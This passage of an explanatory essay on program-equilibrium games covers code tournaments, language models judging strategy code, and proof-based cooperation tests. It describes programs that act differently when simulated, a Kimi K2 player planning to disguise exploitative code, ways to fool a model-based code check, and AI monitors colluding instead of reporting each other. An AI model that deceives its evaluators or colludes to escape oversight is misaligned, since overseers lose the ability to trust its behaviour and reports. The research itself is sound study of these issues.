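| Margaret Sy (random) | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 |
| So8res | 33 | 32.93 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT (random) | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 (random) | 38 | 32.03 |

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes the official top three as evidence that attempts to analyse code failed. The testers did a little better on the averages. Quinn and selbram overtook the random programs, though mainly by defecting. Quinn's program cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators, and selbram's cooperated with nobody. BloodyShrimp's program, which cooperated with opponents that passed its test, came close to Sy's and beat both coin-tossers.

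### What the entries checked

selbram's program ran its opponent and copied the result, but only if the opponent could reproduce its own source code exactly. selbram expected many opponents that simulate each other and wanted to defect against programs that don't. In the official run the program defected in every match. It refused every cooperator, including the three unconditional ones, and accepted no defectors.

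HonoreDB's program first ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot. If the opponent cooperated both times, the program defected, deliberately refusing unconditional cooperators as PrudentBot does. Otherwise it ran the opponent and copied the result. It cooperated with selbram's program, which defected.

HonoreDB suggested a possible reason. When a program rebuilds its own text, the first copy often works like the original but is written slightly differently, and all later copies are identical to the first. In the match, selbram's program read HonoreDB's original code, which would fail the exactness check. In HonoreDB's simulation, it read a copy, which would pass. It may therefore have cooperated in the simulation and defected in the match without selbram planning it.

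The lowest scorer, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, looked for words in the opponent's code. A commenter found that it cooperated with selbram's program because that program contained "quine". The bot would also have cooperated with DefectBot, whose code contains none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". (In Scheme, `eval` runs text as code.) This suggests that it refused to cooperate with programs that contained "eval" or "thread" but not "quine". Many harmless programs fit that description, including the sample entry in the tournament rules, a version of TitForTatBot.

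The entrant caa used two trial runs. According to BloodyShrimp, if the opponent cooperated with CooperateBot, caa's program copied the opponent's move against DefectBot. It therefore cooperated with unconditional cooperators but defected against programs that cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, because it copied their defection against DefectBot. Most designers hope to find these conditional cooperators. BloodyShrimp's program and caa's ended up defecting against each other.

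nshepperd started from PrudentBot's two checks but removed the punishment check, because exploiting CooperateBot would make other programs defect. The program contained its own replacement for `eval`, which did not accept all the arguments that the standard version accepts. As a result, the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used `eval` in the ordinary way. Under the scoring rule, a crash against a cooperator gave nshepperd 2 and the cooperator 0, and a crash against a defector gave nshepperd 0 and the defector 1.

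Another entrant noticed before submitting that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against its own copy, and submitted it anyway.

### Using up the time limit

Quinn's program waited nine seconds before it defected. Under the ten-second limit, a program could run it once and still have a second left to move, but running it twice took 18 seconds and lost the turn. HonoreDB's program began its test with two runs, so it timed out against Quinn's and earned 0, the same as if it had cooperated with a defector. It would have earned 1 by defecting.

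Quinn scored 1 either way, so the delay only lowered the opponent's score, which matters in a contest for first place but not in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In a later contest, stalling an opponent could directly raise a bot's own score. According to *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma*, each bot had one second to run, and if it timed out, it got 0 and its opponent got 3.

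The four longest entries in 2013 ran simulations in a separate thread so that they could stop any that took too long. They still needed a default move for when the timer ran out, which involved the same choice of errors as in Howard's program with its limit of N steps.

### Acting differently in a simulation

The simplest way to pass a trial is to cooperate with the program used in it. Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBots for this reason. A tester that ran its opponent against CooperateBot would see Quinn's program cooperate and would then cooperate with it in the match, where Quinn's program would defect. Quinn was annoyed to find three real CooperateBots in the tournament, because the program lost a point by cooperating with each of them.

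Quinn also prepared for testers that might delete the nine-second pause before running the code. The program compared the time before and after the pause to tell whether a tester had removed it. No entrant had done so, so the check had no effect.

In 2014, other LessWrong users held a tournament for the iterated game, with 100 rounds per match. As Glass notes, the organisers provided a built-in way to simulate an opponent in isolation. An entry called TwoFacedTitBot used it to test whether its opponent was a simulator, by running the opponent against a program that mirrors the other player's moves. A simple simulator would get stuck in an endless regress and time out, and TwoFacedTitBot would then cooperate. Against other opponents, it played tit for tat but defected in the last round. A plain tit-for-tat player, which relies on past moves instead of simulating, therefore cooperated with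 a defector in that round.

Isaac King later held an iterated contest on the prediction market Manifold, for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. King gave entrants a function for simulating opponents, but it ran them slightly differently from the tournament, and some entrants noticed. One entry shut down the process whenever it detected a simulation. This would have stopped the tournament and disqualified the program running the simulation before its test produced a result.

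The winner got around this by rebuilding the tournament's code for running a program, so that opponents couldn't detect the simulation. It then predicted the opponent's present move and its next two moves if the winner defected twice. It played tit for tat if it predicted cooperation followed by two defections, and defected otherwise. Like PrudentBot, it required the opponent both to cooperate and to punish defection. To avoid a regress, it ran the opponent against tit for tat rather than against its own code, so an opponent that treated the two differently could still have misled it.

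### Reacting to the length or wording of the code

Before the 2013 tournament, entrants discussed several ways to stop two simulators from running each other forever. One was a "MimicBot", proposed five years before Oesterheld's paper, that works the same way as εGroundedFairBot. Another was for a program to show its opponent a copy of itself with a counter lowered by one. When the counter reaches zero, the copy simply cooperates.

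BloodyShrimp saw that such a program's code might change length from one copy to the next, and wrote a program to exploit this:

1. Note the length of the opponent's code, then run the opponent.
2. If the opponent reacts by simulating a match in which its own code is replaced by code of a different length, defect.
3. Otherwise, copy the opponent's simulated move.

The trick also works on TitForTatBot, which runs BloodyShrimp's program on CooperateBot. CooperateBot simulates nothing, so no length changes in that run and the program returns C. TitForTatBot then cooperates in the match. But BloodyShrimp's program detects that TitForTatBot replaces its own code with CooperateBot's shorter code, so it defects and earns 3.

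BloodyShrimp had aimed the program at elaborate simulators, but it mostly exploited simple tests like this one. It cooperated with the three CooperateBots and was exploited only once, by an opponent that had moved at random. The length check also hurt the program, because some opponents detected that it would defect and defected too.

A program can also use the length of its opponent's code to guess whether it is being tested. One commenter considered an entry that would loop forever if that code was short enough, reasoning that a more complicated program was probably running it against something simple. This would defeat testers that run their opponents against CooperateBot or DefectBot. Such a tester would never move unless it had a timer, and even then it would learn nothing about how the opponent will treat it and would have to fall back on a default.

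BloodyShrimp's program tried to recognise copies of itself by looking for the token "LightninRoy" in the opponent's code. After the tournament, BloodyShrimp jokingly advised anyone who might face the same entries again to include the token. A defector could include it as easily as a cooperator, a weakness Howard described as the green-beard effect.

Another commenter had planned to estimate from the opponent's code the probability that its move depended on the tester's, and to cooperate if this was at least 1/2. With the tournament's payoffs, a 1/2 chance of gaining 2 from the opponent's cooperation offsets the 1 lost by cooperating. The analysis could not handle every feature of Scheme, and the commenter proposed to count some unfamiliar features as defection. BloodyShrimp replied that this would cause too many mutual defections in a field of programs that copy each other.

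### What a small field of amateur entries can show

One match is enough to show that an error can happen, so the published results show that a defector can get past a test that simulates it, and that a nine-second delay can make a tester lose its turn. They don't show how often such errors would happen elsewhere, or which test is best. At least four of the 21 programs were random, three always cooperated, and nobody entered a plain DefectBot. A few more defectors or conditional cooperators could have changed the ranking.

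The entries also depended on what people had time to write. One entrant first simulated the tournament in Python, found most of the better strategies too hard to write in Scheme, and submitted CooperateBot. Another commenter thought that contestants who wrote elaborate tests had prepared for each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. Because no program played its own copy, we can't tell from the scores which programs would do well in a population that had adopted them, or which form equilibria.

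### Language models that predict what a program will do

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (December 2025), by Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, measured how well language models understand such programs. Its test set, SPARC, has 239 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma from an existing Python library. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether it will cooperate in all 10 rounds against a player that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the right answers by running the programs.

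They tested twelve models: Mistral Small, three versions of Qwen 2.5, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and o4-mini. To check whether the models relied on informative names, they also hid the names of the strategies, and in a third version replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. All of them reasoned before answering, either by design or because they were prompted to.

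| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | Nearly all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Letting the models reason before answering affected their accuracy more than the names in the code did. Mistral Small got only 40.2% right on the original code when it had to answer at once. The models also did significantly worse on the 85 strategies that use randomness, though part of that gap may be unavoidable. A program that cooperates with probability 95% in each round gets through 10 rounds without defecting about 60% of the time, so even a perfect reader would often be wrong about a particular run.

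The best score, 88%, means about 29 mistakes in 239. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so the mistakes could be defectors taken for cooperators, cooperators taken for defectors, or both.

The task in SPARC is also easier than the one a player faces. It concerns a strategy's behaviour towards an unconditional cooperator, and Quinn's program shows that a defector can behave well towards one. The people who wrote the library's strategies weren't trying to fool a reader, whereas an opponent's author may be. The models are now more than a year old and newer ones would probably score higher, but a higher score on a fixed set of programs does not rule out errors on a new program.

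Unlike FairBot, a language model classifies programs without a checked proof, so its test isn't guaranteed to be sound or complete, however accurate it is on average. If the opponent's author can run the same model, they can keep rewriting a defector until the model classifies it as a cooperator. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text and the opponent can run it during the match, the contrary program also defeats the test. A player could instead have the model write a proof and let a proof checker decide. This test would be sound, but it would reject cooperators for which the model finds no proof.

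### Programs that models wrote against each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write programs for repeated contests. In each of 10 stages, two copies of the model described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python code. The two programs then played a 10-round game, during which they could read each other's current code. From the second stage on, each copy of the model could also read its opponent's code from the previous stage.

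The two games were the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour, so cooperating means leaving those coins alone. The prompts defined three types of player. One maximised its score, another did so as cooperatively as possible, and the third could mislead its opponent where that helped.

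In both games, players of every type generally did best against the cooperative type. The other two types exploited it moderately. The deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents, despite its instructions.

GPT-4o classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. It found no link in only 9.9% of cases. The cooperative players mostly wrote defences, while the deceptive players attempted exploitation the most and were the only ones to use feints often. These labels come from another model's reading of code and descriptions, so they may also be wrong.

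The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. These strategies respond to earlier rounds, which a one-shot game doesn't have, so the result does not show that models can write a good cooperation test for a one-shot game.

To study evolving populations, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner took the average payoffs between the three types and calculated how the types' shares would change. If xᵢ is the share of type i, it grows at the rate

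xᵢ × (average payoff of type i − average payoff of the whole population).

In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive players were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. The calculation treats the payoffs between types as fixed, so it can't show what would happen if the models kept rewriting their programs as the population changed.

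### A program meant to look harmless

The paper prints one deceptive player's plan in full. In the ninth stage of a Coin Game, the player worked out that its opponent always followed a simple rule for choosing which coin to chase. It planned to try each of its own possible moves, predict the opponent's reply, and choose the move with the best difference in score.

The plan also included ways to hide this. The code would reuse the opponent's functions to look familiar, give the prediction step a bland name, and include a decoy function that seemed to follow a simple rule but never determined the move. A comment would describe the program as a slightly improved version of that rule.

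Little of the disguise reached the finished program. It has no decoy and no comments (the instructions for writing code banned comments), and anyone who follows its main loop can see the prediction step. It still has the borrowed functions and bland names, but these would mislead only a reader who relied on names, and the SPARC results suggest that good models rely on names very little.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without telling either copy what the other would write. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Both copies had the same instructions to look for similarity, so these figures measure how often the programs refused likely partners, but not how often they would accept a defector. One heuristic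 in the prompt was to consider cooperating with opponents whose code had fewer than five lines, and DefectBot's code is that short.

### Strategies written in English

Glass replaced the programs with short English documents. In each match, each player gets one turn to either share a sum equally or take all of it, and a language model decides which after reading both documents. Over the two turns, a player earns 7.55 for taking when the other shares, 6.87 when both share, 4.11 when both take, and 3.43 for sharing when the other takes, so the match has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

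Glass entered nine strategies, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions. Treating sharing as cooperation, the published decisions give these counts of errors, which are an original calculation:

| Strategy | Rule | Takers it shared with | Sharers it took from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with it | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators that aren't overly generous | 0 | 4 |
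| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional sharer | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that reciprocate | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 1 | 0 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the other would share with each other | 1 | 0 |
| Intelligence | Share if the other's choice depends on its opponent | 2 | 1 |
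| Generous | Always share | 4 | 0 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 |

The strategies appear in order of their final scores. The top three never shared with a taker. Selfish didn't either, but it came last because only Generous shared with it. Some rejections were policy rather than mistakes. For example, Cooperation coalition punishes strategies that share with defectors, and Chivalry punishes strategies that take from the innocent, so they take from each other although both are meant to support cooperation.

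Mirror made no errors, which is possible because none of the other eight documents was written to contradict it. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and not sharing are both consistent, as with two programs that copy each other, so the result depends on how the model interprets them. Claude chose sharing because it read Mirror as similar to tit for tat.

Glass repeated the decisions with two newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original on 79 of the 81, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 78. This shows that the readings are consistent, but not that they are correct, since the documents have no behaviour apart from what a model decides. In eight cases, all involving Chivalry's document, Claude Fable 5's safety filters wrongly flagged the text as a cybersecurity risk and blocked the request, so an older model decided instead. A player relying on Claude Fable 5 alone would have had no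 verdict in those matches and would have needed a default move.

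## What each error costs and how to choose

With the payoffs used here, a program loses 1 by accepting a defector and 2 by turning away a conditional cooperator. Accepting opponents that are hard to read can therefore raise its payoff, provided nobody writes defectors to exploit this. If authors can read the test before they write their programs, disguised defectors spread until accepting such opponents no longer raises the payoff. Experiments with small libraries of programs favour DUPOC(k), but those libraries contain no defectors written to escape detection.

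### Unclear opponents in a fixed population

Suppose a program judges most of its opponents correctly but can't classify the rest. Let h be the share of all opponents that are conditional cooperators too hard to verify, and d the share that are defectors too hard to expose. The program can't tell these two groups apart, so it has to treat them alike. The comparison below is an original calculation.

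| | Refuse unclear opponents | Accept unclear opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard-to-verify conditional cooperator** | 0 | 2 |
| **Hard-to-expose defector** | 0 | −1 |
| **Average over all matches** | 0 | 2h − d |

A program that judged every opponent correctly would earn 2h from these opponents. Compared with that, refusing them all loses 2h and accepting them all loses d. Accepting is better when d is below 2h, that is, when more than a third of the unclear opponents would cooperate. If h is 10% and d is 5%, refusing loses an average of 0.2 per match and accepting loses 0.05.

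The threshold depends on the payoffs. Critch uses 3, 2, 1 and 0, as the 2013 tournament did. Each error then lowers the payoff by 1, so accepting unclear opponents is worthwhile only if more than half of them would cooperate.

Unconditional cooperators change the comparison because a program earns 3 by refusing them and 2 by accepting them. If a share u of all opponents are unconditional cooperators that are too hard to verify, accepting is better when d + u is below 2h.

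The share h should include only opponents that would cooperate if the program accepted them. DUPOC(k) is a conditional cooperator, but it defects against CUPOD(k), even though CUPOD(k) accepts it, because it can't prove that CUPOD(k) will cooperate. A program that accepts unclear opponents may itself be too unclear for some conditional cooperators, and those conditional cooperators belong in d.

### When authors read the test first

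Now suppose authors choose their programs after reading the test. Against a program that accepts unclear opponents, a disguised defector earns 3 and a cooperator earns 2. Authors who want the highest payoff will switch to disguised defectors, so d grows. Once d passes 2h, the program does better by refusing unclear opponents.

Disguised defectors earn 0 if everyone refuses them, while openly cooperative programs still earn 2. Authors then have a reason to switch back to openly cooperative programs, so d falls and accepting once again earns more than refusing.

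We can work out where the two pressures balance. Suppose the hard-to-verify cooperators can't be made any clearer, so h is fixed, and that unclear opponents are accepted in a fraction a of matches. A disguised defector averages 3a, so it does as well as an open cooperator when a = 2/3. Accepting unclear programs gains nothing on average over refusing them when d = 2h, so with h at 10%, disguised defectors would make up 20% of opponents. The shares might also cycle around these values without settling.

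A single program can remove the reward for disguise by accepting unclear opponents at random with a probability a little below 2/3, so that an author does better to cooperate openly. The same limit applies to εGroundedFairBot, and both programs need random draws that opponents can't predict. If the honest but unclear opponents respond by cooperating equally often, the program averages almost 4/3 against each of them, instead of the 0 it would earn by refusing. If they defect because its cooperation isn't certain, it loses almost 2/3 on average against each.

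The argument for refusal holds only if authors can adapt and disguise takes little effort. Authors can't adapt if they finished their programs before anyone knew the test, and a natural process doesn't adapt to the test at all. In those cases, a designer with good estimates of h and d can use the comparison for a fixed population.

Disguise is not worthwhile if it lowers an author's payoff by at least 1 per match, because a disguised defector then nets no more than the 2 it could earn by cooperating. In the basic program game it lowers the payoff by almost nothing, since padding is enough to hide DefectBot from CUPOD(k). A tournament organiser could discourage disguise by limiting program length, which rules out long padding, or by charging for computing time, which penalises defectors that hide their move behind a long calculation.

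### Rewarding cooperation that is easy to verify

Critch and colleagues argue that a sound test improves the programs around it, because programmers who want mutual cooperation with DUPOC(k) have to write code that it can analyse. Cooperators whose code is too tangled for the proof search to follow ("spaghetti code") get no reward.

DUPOC(k) rewards easily verified cooperation, and it also rewards programs that reward such cooperation. Critch calls a program G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever a short enough proof shows that its opponent will cooperate with it. G is the extra proof length the program allows for longer opponents. With large enough budgets, DUPOC(k) and G-fair programs cooperate with each other.

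Critch and colleagues suggest that DUPOCs could therefore have a powerful effect on a population. They leave open which conditions would cause a population with some DUPOCs to evolve until every program was G-fair.

Honest programs that are hard to read also lose payoff when a test fails to recognize that they will cooperate. A conditional cooperator that DUPOC(k) can't verify earns 0 instead of the 2 a readable one would earn, and an unconditional cooperator it can't verify earns −1. Programmers could simplify these programs, but the simpler versions might do their other work less well. How simple a program has to be depends on the tester's proof budget, since a proof that fits within a billion characters may not fit within a million.

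DUPOC(k) has a drawback too, since it loses 2 whenever it rejects a conditional cooperator. A sound test is therefore easier to justify when most honest authors can make their programs clear with little effort than when the population includes many programs that nobody knows how to simplify.

### Proofs that opponents supply

The author of a cooperative program usually knows why it cooperates and may be able to write the proof. A commenter on *AI cooperation in practice*, a LessWrong post about programs that search for proofs, suggested that programs hand each other their proofs so that neither has to search. Each program would receive the opponent's code together with a proof, and would do the following:

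1. Check whether the proof shows that the opponent cooperates with any program whose own proof passes this same check.
2. Play C if it does, and D otherwise.

The diagonal lemma allows the check to refer to itself. A program X that follows these two steps has a short proof of its own, because its code plays C whenever the opponent's proof passes. This requires neither a long search nor Löb's theorem.

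The test is sound if the proof system proves only true statements and X always submits its valid proof. When X accepts an opponent, the opponent's proof shows that it cooperates with every program whose proof passes. X's proof passes, so the opponent cooperates with X.

CooperateBot passes if its author attaches a proof, and fails otherwise. A program that exploits every CooperateBot can't pass, because some CooperateBots carry valid proofs. X therefore rejects such a program even if it would have cooperated with X. To avoid this error, X could require only a proof about the current match, but authors would then need a suitable proof for each opponent.

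Software engineers use the same division of labour in proof-carrying code. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) explains that someone who wants to run code from an untrusted source can require a proof that the code meets its specification, and then only has to check the proof. The code can also carry hints that make the proof easy to reconstruct, such as loop invariants, statements that remain true each time a loop repeats. Alternatively, programmers can write the code in a style that is easy to check.

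Checking a supplied proof avoids the exponential computation a search requires. An author can also spend months finding a general proof and then use it in every match.

Supplied proofs don't help with every program that cooperates. For the program that scrambles a number a billion times before it cooperates, the proof may be too long to check. Authors who don't know why their program cooperates, as may happen with a large neural network, have no proof to supply.

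The practice also makes the remaining unclear opponents less trustworthy. Suppose h is 10% and d is 5%, so accepting unclear opponents is the better choice. If most of the honest authors then attach proofs, h might fall to 2%, while d stays at 5% because no defector has a valid proof. Accepting the opponents that are still unclear would then lose an average of 0.01 per match.

Critch and colleagues describe a version for human institutions called a "cooperative affidavit". Two institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and attach the records to a signed statement that both will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and both can follow the document's argument, the statement is self-fulfilling. The affidavit only gives each institution the evidence its policy requires; it isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

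### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied which programs players would choose from a library of eight, all with large proof budgets. Seven have appeared above: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot, DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k). The eighth, OBot, cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

They used the outcomes of all the matches to list the equilibria, including those where players choose at random among several programs. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which all the other equilibria can be built by mixing. These fall into three connected groups:

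| Extreme equilibria | Programs that players use | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | DUPOC(k), alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 100% | 2 |
| 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 61% | 1.5 |
| 4 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC(k) with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of them, and CUPOD(k) appears in none.

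The figure of 1/9 comes from making two switches unprofitable. Let c be the probability of CooperateBot and t the probability of TitForTatBot. A player who switches to DefectBot earns 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, so c can be at most 2/3. A player who switches to OBot earns 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DUPOC(k), so 2c + 3t can be at most 2. Under these limits, c + t is at most 8/9, reached when c = 2/3 and t = 2/9, so DUPOC(k) must have a probability of at least 1/9.

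CUPOD(k) does badly here for reasons largely unrelated to disguise. Its budget is large enough to detect that DefectBot defects, so CUPOD(k) is exploited only by DUPOC(k) among the programs in the library. But two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other, so players who both use it can't fully cooperate.

DUPOC(k) also avoids the main loss from a sound test. The three cooperators it rejects, DBot, EBot and CUPOD(k), cooperate anyway, so it earns 3 from each. No conditional cooperator in the library punishes DUPOC(k) for failing to verify its cooperation, so the loss of 2h in the worked example never occurs.

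### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Players may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 populations in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. Each started with a random mixture of the eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation.

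In 955 populations, DUPOC(k), CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived. DUPOC(k) survived with only TitForTatBot in 30, with only CooperateBot in 7, and by itself in 8. Its final share ranged from 15% to 100%.

These three programs earn 2 from each other whatever their shares, so the simulation doesn't favour DUPOC(k) once the defectors are gone. But the other two depend on it for protection, because DefectBot, DBot and EBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots. Exploiters could return if chance events reduced DUPOC(k)'s share far enough, though the simulation doesn't include such events.

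Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with other libraries:

| Library | Extreme equilibria | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven programs (without CUPOD(k)) | 21 | 100% |
| Eight programs | 21 | 100% |
| Ten programs (adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot) | 35 | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs (also adding CIMCIC(k) and DIMDID(k)) | 69 | 100% |

DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DUPOC(k). DefectBot earns 3 from it and DUPOC(k) earns 0, which helps DefectBot early on. Once DUPOC(k) is rare and nearly all the other programs are DefectBots and OBots, DUPOC(k) gains only when it meets a copy of itself. At a share of one in a million, it outscores DefectBot by about two millionths of a point per match, so it recovers extremely slowly. In 23 of the 1,000 populations, defection still prevailed when the simulation ended. Adding CIMCIC(k), which DupocTrollBot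 doesn't single out, restored full cooperation in every run.

Another check covered the undecided matches, where the main analysis assumes that DUPOC(k) can't prove that DBot and EBot will cooperate. If it can, it earns 2 from each instead of 3. The fully cooperative group of equilibria stays the same, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, and 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 populations were still defecting at the end.

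### Deciding from partial information

Programs in the standard game read their opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied a version in which each program receives only a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. They adapted DUPOC(k) as follows:

1. For each program on the list, search for a proof that it would cooperate.
2. Add up the probabilities of the programs for which the search succeeds.
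3. Play C if the total is at least α, and D otherwise.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much evidence the program needs. The other seven programs were adapted in the same way. Each runs its usual decision on every possible opponent and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with.

The adapted DUPOC(k) is no longer sound. Suppose α is 0.8 and the list gives a probability of 0.85 to programs that provably cooperate and 0.15 to DefectBot. DUPOC(k) then cooperates, and earns −1 if its opponent is DefectBot. In that case every proof it found is correct, but none is about its opponent. The proofs also describe what a program does when it is given its opponent's exact identity, but in the match the opponent has only a list of possibilities too.

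To vary the amount of information, Duclaux and colleagues gave higher probabilities to programs that resemble the real opponent. If j is the real opponent, the probability of program i is proportional to

exp(−distance(i, j)/T),

where a smaller T concentrates the probability on the closest programs. They measured distance in two ways. One counts the opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. The other counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

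They defined transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions. A transparency of 0.14 means the information removes about 0.42 bits on average, and a transparency of 1 means it identifies the opponent exactly.

Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at these levels:

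| α | Transparency needed, comparing behaviour | Transparency needed, comparing code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information before they can sustain cooperation. At α = 1, they need to know exactly which program they face, because any uncertainty leaves some probability on DefectBot, and DUPOC(k) then never cooperates.

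The change at each threshold is abrupt. With α = 0.8 and the behavioural measure, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection except in a few narrow ranges. In those ranges they cycle among CUPOD(k), DUPOC(k), EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperate about 20% of the time.

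These clean thresholds depend on the convention for undecided matches. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher values of α, cooperative equilibria also exist in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

Programs can therefore sustain cooperation without a sound test. At α = 0.5, programs that risk exploitation can cooperate in equilibrium with very little information about each other. Every α in the table is stricter than the break-even point of one third for a fixed population.

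Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on cooperation that a designer wants to prevent. Suppose two AI systems are meant to report each other's misconduct. If each does better by reporting, but both do better if both stay silent than if both report, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation is collusion. A designer would then want the systems to reject each other, and might do this by limiting what they can learn about one another. The experiments don't test this on real AI systems.

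### What a hand-picked library can establish

Duclaux and colleagues state that their claims about equilibria hold only relative to the chosen library. However, two copies of DUPOC(k) with a large budget are in equilibrium whatever other programs exist.

The mixed equilibria are less secure. In one of them, players choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DUPOC(k) with probability 1/3. Someone could break this equilibrium by adding a program that defects if the opponent's text is exactly CooperateBot's and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC(k) can easily verify that this program will cooperate with it, so the new program averages 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, or about 2.67, while everybody else earns 2. The minimum share of 1/9 for DUPOC(k) depends on nobody having written such a program.

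*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* analyses a different library of nine programs and also finds a broad range of cooperative equilibria. This makes it less likely that cooperation depends on one particular selection of programs, but it doesn't show which programs people would submit.

The random starting mixtures also matter because they give every program some share of the population, so DUPOC(k) usually has copies of itself to cooperate with. A single DUPOC(k) among DefectBots would earn 0, the same as the DefectBots, and would have no advantage until a second copy arrived.

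To test the case for refusing unclear opponents, an experiment would need a library with hard-to-analyse cooperators and defectors, and authors who can replace their programs after seeing the results. It would also need a realistic penalty for disguise and for proof searches, which these experiments don't penalise.
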